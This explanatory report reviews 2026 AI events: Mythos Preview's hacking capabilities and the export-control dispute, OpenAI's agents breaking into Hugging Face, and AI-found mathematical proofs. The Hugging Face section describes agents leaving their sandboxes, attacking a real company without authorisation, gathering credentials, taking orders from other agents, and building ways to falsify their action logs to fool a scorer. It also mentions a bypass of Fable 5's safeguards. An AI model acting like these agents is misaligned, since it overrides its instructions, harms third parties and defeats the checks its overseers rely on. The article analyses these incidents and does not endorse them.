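AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the simulated attack, which covers a whole company network. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulation was also easier than many real targets, because nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that the tests were not enough to determine how the model would do against good defences.

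Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is better evidence than the 2025 espionage campaign that AI can replace expertise as well as labour, but software engineers at an AI company have much more technical skill than ordinary beginners. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users of the model and its OpenAI rival still needed skilled people to direct the work and check the results.

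### Seven months ahead of trend

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploits, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted the models by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

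Epoch AI suggests that people who reported the two models as equally good had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The gain in finding flaws is much harder to establish. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, so the increase is weak evidence that newer models are better at finding flaws. A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget, though Epoch AI found no suitable public test.

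The maintainers of curl, a heavily inspected piece of software for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined their code. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. The security company AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This is weaker evidence than curl's result, because recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program without a hint.

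Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This helps because a person has to check each report. When outside specialists reviewed 198 of the model's reports for Anthropic, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

Anthropic's model is seven months ahead of the trend, which also limits what keeping it secret can achieve. If other developers keep improving at the usual rate, they will reach the same level about seven months later, whether or not Anthropic releases the model. Project Glasswing could therefore give defenders a short head start.

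### A public version and an export-control order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Only approved users had access to Mythos 5. Separate AI systems screened each request to Fable 5, and an older, weaker model answered those about hacking, biology or chemistry. The older model answered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

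Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and did not find one, though AISI made some progress in a short trial. One week before the release, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release.

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

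Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any trick. This is a good argument that the demonstration itself added little risk, but it is less reassuring about what else the method might unlock, which was presumably the government's concern.

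The order's legal basis was untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 export law and on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Officials had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. One of Anthropic's customers sued. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told Congress that other government departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

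On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

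The officials were worried about misuse, but they used nationality as a stand-in for bad intent. As written, the order cut off a foreign engineer at Anthropic but not an American criminal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) also notes that the government gave no public reason for singling out one company. This led some people to suspect the order was connected to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

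### What happened in the autumn

On 3 November Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in attacks in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had seen a surge in the number of flaws being discovered, but not yet a matching rise in attackers using them. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, had said that AI would transform attack and defence within months rather than years.

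Three weeks later the agency reported that it had in fact seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes this mostly to people who combine software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capabilities. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks knocked services offline and others left intruders with a foothold inside a network.

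AI-assisted attacks can become more common without the total number of attacks rising, because criminals who would have attacked anyway may have started using AI, as office workers did. Measuring the added harm would require comparing the total number of successful attacks, or the losses from them, with what would have happened without AI. The warnings do not establish how much harm AI has added, although making attacks cheaper and faster would normally lead to more of them.

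Counts of software flaws are more precise but easy to misread. Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in a month, as Martin reports. Suppose that the number of flaws recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, and that attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. The steady share sounds comforting, but a constant share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

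1% × 50,000 = 500

1% × 100,000 = 1,000

So attackers could exploit twice as many flaws as the year before even if the percentage stayed steady. A steady percentage would still be evidence against the fear that they will soon exploit nearly everything AI can find.

In the spring, repairs lagged far behind discovery. In April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic said many of the partners had also begun using the model to write the repairs.

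Anthropic withholds the details of flaws that developers have not yet patched, so an attacker would have to find them independently. The danger grows as more people get models that can find such flaws. A patch also protects only those who install it, and Mythos Preview could build exploits for flaws that developers had fixed but for which many users had not yet installed the patch.

### A problem for ordinary security

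Many security specialists think that routine defences can contain hackers who use language models. They recommend installing updates promptly, limiting who can log in and keeping records of network activity. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called Mythos Preview a real technical advance but thought that the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the British agency NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want.

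The autumn attacks fit this view well, since they relied on old weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. They also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put defences at the targets of attacks. Updating the victims' software might have stopped the attackers, whereas withholding Mythos Preview could not have, because they were using open models.

A hospital that needs a month to test a security update was taking a modest risk when attackers needed weeks to exploit the flaw it fixes. The risk is much larger if they need only an afternoon. Updates don't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

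On 1 December, NCSC took a more urgent tone in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had not planted any flaw for them to find. NCSC still gave the conventional advice to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours. Few organisations can currently install updates that quickly, so the view that ordinary security is enough depends on a standard that most do not meet.

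### General ability that appeared in hacking

People who see language models as a route to general intelligence look more at where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit software flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws.

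If that is right, a developer cannot easily build a model that is excellent at programming but useless at hacking. With Fable 5, Anthropic left the ability in the model and screened requests. The same reasoning suggests that other dangerous skills will probably arrive as by-products too. In biology, for example, Anthropic reports that models of this class, without specific training, beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy.

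Programming and hacking are closely related, however. Both require close reading of code, and both produce results a computer can check, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Developers can train models very effectively on such tasks. Mythos Preview is therefore strong evidence that skill transfers between similar tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about tasks such as running a company or choosing a research question.

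Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model's jump in capability was roughly on trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build bigger models. He still thinks it crossed a threshold in hacking.

Users told the model to look for flaws, and it did. Nothing in this evidence suggests that it had its own goal of breaking into systems. The case supports the view that language models are becoming more generally capable, but it does not show whether a more capable model would attack a system without being asked to.

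### The charge of marketing

When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it is also saying that the product is very powerful. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat announcements of new models as advertising to customers and investors, and complains that writers such as Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours repeated Anthropic's claims with little analysis. Wiblin replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether they had been. Yann LeCun also accused the companies of advertising in this way in November 2026, though his own AI company gives him a commercial interest too.

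Anthropic's conduct gives the critics some support. The company praised its safeguards a week after writing that nobody had good enough ones, and Project Glasswing introduced a costly new model to some of the world's largest software buyers. After their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also chose which flaws to publicise, and most of its findings were secret when it announced them.

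But the warnings can be accurate even if they also serve as advertising. AISI, which sells no models, found a clear advance. Epoch AI tested the accusation and rejected it for exploits, but found mixed evidence on discovering flaws. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its secret findings, so it cannot later invent or alter them without being caught. The warnings also hurt Anthropic, because they helped to create the political climate in which the government made it switch off its two best models for more than two weeks.

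The charge would be stronger if older models found as many real flaws for the same money, because Anthropic's claimed leap in discovery would then look like the result of a large budget. It would also be stronger if models as capable as Mythos Preview spread without safeguards and successful attacks hardly increased. A large rise in damage that investigators traced to such models would support the company, provided that they could rule out a general increase in crime. In June Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. On that timeline, their effect on attacks could be tested between December 2026 and June 2027.

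## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. Misuse requires a person who means to do harm, and investigators have found no such person here. People have argued about whether the agents escaped human control or OpenAI ran a careless experiment, and there is good evidence for both.

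### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had worked out that a system of AI agents carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model they ran on. It described an "attacker" who might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model without any. Misuse was a sensible first guess, since the company's log of more than 17,000 actions would look much the same whether or not a criminal had started the agents.

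Safeguards against misuse also hindered Hugging Face. When it tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, their filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

Five days after that announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The table gives the main dates, and those before the break-in come from OpenAI's August technical report.

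| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages, and an OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test whose agents are using an improvised message board, and they let it run |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI begins repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
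| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full account, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

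California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI*.

### A test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. They worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

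OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The tests also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewers that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning during many of its training runs, but did not use it on these tests.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public. Researchers had not deliberately built either model to misbehave.

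These conditions limit what the incident can show about ordinary products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later experiment, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding computer systems when the company restored ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions.

A hundredfold reduction is large, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each has a probability p of attempting a break-in, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of n agents will try is

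P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20,000 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is 86%. One attempt can also lead to many more. In July a single agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. They took no payment and studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the trouble to impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, though they did not intend this. OpenAI's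 models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some got out of their sandboxes, and some found they could leave messages for other agents on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

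Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine each agent's record and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents spent the following days trying to learn how the supposed check worked and how to fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues.

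OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after test solutions. The revised motive, defeating the means of checking their work, is somewhat more worrying than stealing answers to get a good mark. The agents developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another, and at least 7% of the records contained small trials of it. They aimed these efforts at an automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though a falsified record would still mislead a person who read it.

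The investigation has serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential material. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or a later episode in which agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. The records were so long that the investigators had to hand most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making several errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigation's account of what happened is probably more reliable than its explanation of why.

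### A warning about loss of control

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that agents can now get round technical barriers and do dangerous things that no person directed. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and subtitled "we are losing control of AI agents", goes further and argues that a loss of control over powerful systems could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, this was a major warning and might be the last.

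The best evidence for this reading is that many agents recognised, in what they wrote before joining the attack, that it was outside their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and carried on. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because the group might find them useful. People who worry about advanced AI have long predicted this. Access and resources help with almost any goal, so a system good at pursuing goals may seek them without anyone asking it to. Other agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores to get information for the rest.

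The agents also readily followed one another's orders. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, which may explain why they accepted orders from unfamiliar agents.

A few agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't". The agents ran on at most two models, so the same model could evidently either take part or refuse.

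Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues use a strict one, under which regaining control must be very difficult or impossible, and this case falls well short of it. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI began stopping the tests once it understood what was happening. Most of the agents on the message board had already stopped at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained.

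The attack does qualify on a looser definition, since the agents did harm that nobody intended and OpenAI did not notice for eight days. OpenAI's claim that such models make loss-of-control incidents possible fits the facts better than the 80,000 Hours subtitle. A forecast of catastrophe must also assume that more capable agents would resist being shut down, and the July attack gives little evidence for or against this.

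The agents' skill was also very uneven. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and kept a complicated operation going for days. But they also interfered with one another, and most of the actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed. Their work added nothing to their scores because they never tested their belief about the scorer by submitting a flag. Their hacking was impressive, but they showed poor judgement about its purpose, which makes the incident hard to reconcile with any simple view of how intelligent these systems are.

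Similar incidents elsewhere make this one less likely to have been a fluke. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. Anthropic blamed these on an outside evaluator's configuration mistake. Britain's AISI found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. The two rates, about 0.002% and 8%, are not comparable because the tests were different and AISI counted attempts as well as intrusions.

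### Leaky sandboxes and bad engineering

Yann LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, blames the people who built the test. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in an interview (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He thinks the sandboxes were horribly designed, the incidents were "totally preventable", and many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of computer security.

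He is right about the sandboxes. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its security, and it says the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with this incident in mind. Even so, staff had several chances to stop the agents with the tools they already had.

LeCun's other claim is wrong if "asked" refers to the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other. It is closer to the truth if "asked" refers to training. OpenAI found that attempts to tamper with the testing environment had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had reinforced them. The agents did what training had rewarded even though their instructions forbade it. That is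 misalignment, so on this interpretation LeCun is describing the problem he dismisses.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, has a similar complaint. Asked in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) whether the incident was "fear marketing" or something new, he said it was both, but above all bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He considers "superintelligence" a science-fiction term that is harmless in conversation but damaging when it dominates public debate. He expects "doomers" to turn such episodes into stories about self-aware agents looking for a way to destroy humanity.

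Chemists set off explosions on purpose in places built to contain them, and OpenAI thought it was doing something similar. Jordan's comparison is therefore a better argument for stronger containment than against running the test. He also said that OpenAI let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. The instructions contradict the first claim, but the training record gives some support to the second. Neither OpenAI nor METR has claimed that the agents were self-aware, and a program doesn't need to be self-aware to break into a company.

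Either a secure sandbox or agents that stayed within their task would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI blamed both failures, in an account that CyberScoop summarised as a systemic failure of alignment and security. Experts disagree about whether security or alignment will matter more as models improve. If LeCun is right, competent security engineers can end these incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who doubt that better security will be enough. Their argument is stronger, because the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, and more capable agents will presumably find more of them. AISI's trouble with its own tests also suggests that the problem isn't limited to careless companies.

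Gary Marcus is at least as sceptical as LeCun about the intelligence of language models, but he reaches a different conclusion. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he expects more incidents of this type and sees no clear plan for preventing them.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, bases its interpretation on *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the way the systems are built.

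Perrow's two properties were complexity, meaning that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee, and tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Together, these minor faults caused part of the core to melt.

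*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the internet, and a bug made it disable about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The alarm led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team. The foundation argues that accidents that do limited damage are valuable because institutions can learn from them, and it would rather build the capacity to respond than ban categories of experiment.

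OpenAI's system was certainly complex in Perrow's sense. Agents used a service for installing software as a message board, their training in teamwork carried over to tasks they were supposed to do alone, and a passage in a research paper led hundreds of them to look for a check that did not exist. That combination would have been very hard to predict.

However, the system was not tightly coupled. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the break-in, and OpenAI could have stopped the test at any point without damaging anything, which the operators of an overheating reactor cannot do. Fairly ordinary vigilance might have prevented the break-in, so it is a poor example of an accident that even perfect management could not avoid.

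Perrow also concluded from his theory that society might have to redesign or give up technologies whose normal accidents would be catastrophic. The foundation acknowledges this and replies that society can accept the accidents when they cost less than rebuilding the technology. That is reasonable for accidents like the Morris worm, but it depends on the next accident also costing less than a rebuild. The July attack gives no assurance of that, since the agents chose their target for the information they thought it held about a test.

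The same essay quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice-president of strategic futures, who is more troubled by the possibility that malicious people will deploy swarms of agents on purpose, with help that the July agents lacked. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview in which Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations says he had expected the first attack of this kind to come from criminals. The incident was not misuse, but it showed people who might misuse agents what agents can do. Agents that obey a stranger's "GO" might also obey a criminal who found their message board.

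### Management and liability

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the organisation that ran the test. Recorded Future, which sells security services, accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but argues that OpenAI should then have compensated with stricter network isolation, live monitoring and an automatic cut-off. It rejects both the idea that the agents had human-like intent and the idea that the incident was a harmless laboratory accident.

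The governance reading fits the timeline best. OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in late May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the board was. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" when he opened an inquiry in September. If the leaders did not know, the failure may have been more one of communication than of recklessness, though management is responsible for making sure such news reaches the top. The governance reading explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked anyone.

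Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC on 21 September that the incident "is the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). He also said that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

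Bessent was answering a question about blame, which people often mistake for one about causes. A dog's owner may be liable for a bite even if the dog was out of control. Hendrix writes that many observers took OpenAI's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident" as an attempt to shift the blame onto its AI. *A big week for AI denialism*, a column in the newsletter Platformer, sensibly replies that laboratories can be responsible for models they do not fully control. Its writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also rejects the theory that the attack was a marketing stunt, since OpenAI had hacked a partner and failed to notice for days.

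California's lawsuit will depend partly on what OpenAI could have foreseen. The sightings in May and June help the state's case. OpenAI can answer that it repaired the known weakness before resuming testing, and that the agents then used a different one. That answer is weaker because its staff did not ask why the agents were looking for weaknesses.

### The alarm in September

In early September Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a widely shared post that staff at the AI companies believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jordan was scathing about such resignations. He said the young people at these companies are naive, have little engineering experience and enjoy feeling virtuous, and that they give up less than they claim because they already have stock options. LeCun blames the "paranoia" of effective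 altruists, whose movement devotes much of its attention to the risks of AI.

Neither reply addresses whether Coxon is right. His post is reasonable evidence of what some insiders think, and other signs suggest the worry is widespread. In late July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. But people can want to slow down without expecting extinction by 2030, and even a sincere belief among insiders is only weak evidence that the belief is true. Insiders know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also spend their days among people who share their assumptions, which is the part of Jordan's complaint that deserves an answer.

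On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Jordan called such appeals "theater" and suspected that the companies wanted an excuse for missing financial targets after going public. OpenAI had already put its largest planned training run on hold in August, at some cost to itself. Two days after Amodei's essay, a YouGov poll found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. The poll does not show how much of that concern came from the break-in, Coxon's post or the companies' own warnings.

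A less dramatic warning came later that month from an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Joe. *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) describes his complaint that AI safety researchers and security specialists are not working together. Safety researchers know how models behave and how they deceive the people testing them. Security specialists have spent years learning to think like attackers, but in Joe's view they know very little about how companies train models, how swarms of agents behave or how to tell when a model is misaligned. He thinks this divide could do "great harm to the world". Some readers objected that he was asking for sympathy while helping to build the technology.

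OpenAI's handling of the warnings in June and July closely fits his description. On 27 June, security staff traced an alert to agents that were passing messages and probing the network, and advised that the test could continue. After the outage in July, responders closed the hole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the damaged service, which would have been a sound response to a human intruder. The rebuilding also erased the message board, but those in charge did not know how important the board was. They restarted the tests with agents that had learned in training to look for one another, and within about a day the agents built a new board.

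## The mathematical proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and AI systems had solved dozens of other open problems in the previous six months. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into a company to learn how to fool a scorer that did not exist. A proof is much harder to fake than a score, because a computer can check every step, so these results are unusually firm evidence of what language models can do. People who accept the results still disagree about whether AI has reached general intelligence.

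### Six months of results

According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), the run of proofs began in May, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart; larger results came after it.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Ten problems, each open for at least ten years | OpenAI's Astra |
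| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI |
| 6 October | 372 full or partial solutions to open problems | An internal OpenAI model |
| 26 October | Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | An internal OpenAI model |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude |

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

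ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. They conjectured that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some that are easy to locate, lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The logarithmic integral, li(x), is a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, this estimate is off by at most √x × ln(x) / 25.1 for x above 2,657. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and Schoenfeld's formula limits the error there to about 1.1 million, or 0.003%. The actual error is 38,263. Mathematicians could already count the primes up to a trillion, but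 they now have the same guarantee for numbers so large that nobody could count the primes below them.

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down Yang–Mills theory in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts, and physicists use a quantum version of it to describe the strong nuclear force. Their calculations agree very well with experiments, but nobody had proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) until OpenAI's model did. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problem also asks for a proof of the "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, which has not yet been proved.

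According to a column on the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI announced results in two other fields on the same day. One was a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain hard problems.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Each statement in a proof must follow from earlier ones, and human referees can miss a gap, especially in a long argument. Lean, a tool explained for lay readers in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), removes most of that risk. The writer states the theorem and every step of the proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. A proof that passes is valid whether a person or a language model wrote it.

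However, someone still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless programmer might write that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for all natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean would accept it as well formed, but nobody could prove it. A subtler mistake is more dangerous because it could produce a true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one.

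Xena's guide therefore recommends four checks, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's proof passed all of them within a day. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not a variant. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

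The last check mattered more than usual in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. People began to wonder whether an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), a Lean developer says he has not yet seen an agent try this unless asked to. Even so, he had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and it was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. The precaution seems sensible after what OpenAI's agents did in July.

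The first of the four checks exposed a problem with the Yang–Mills result. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

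*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42% of the 372 results released on 6 October came with a complete Lean proof. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to settle an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise. Three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error.

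### How the systems found the proofs

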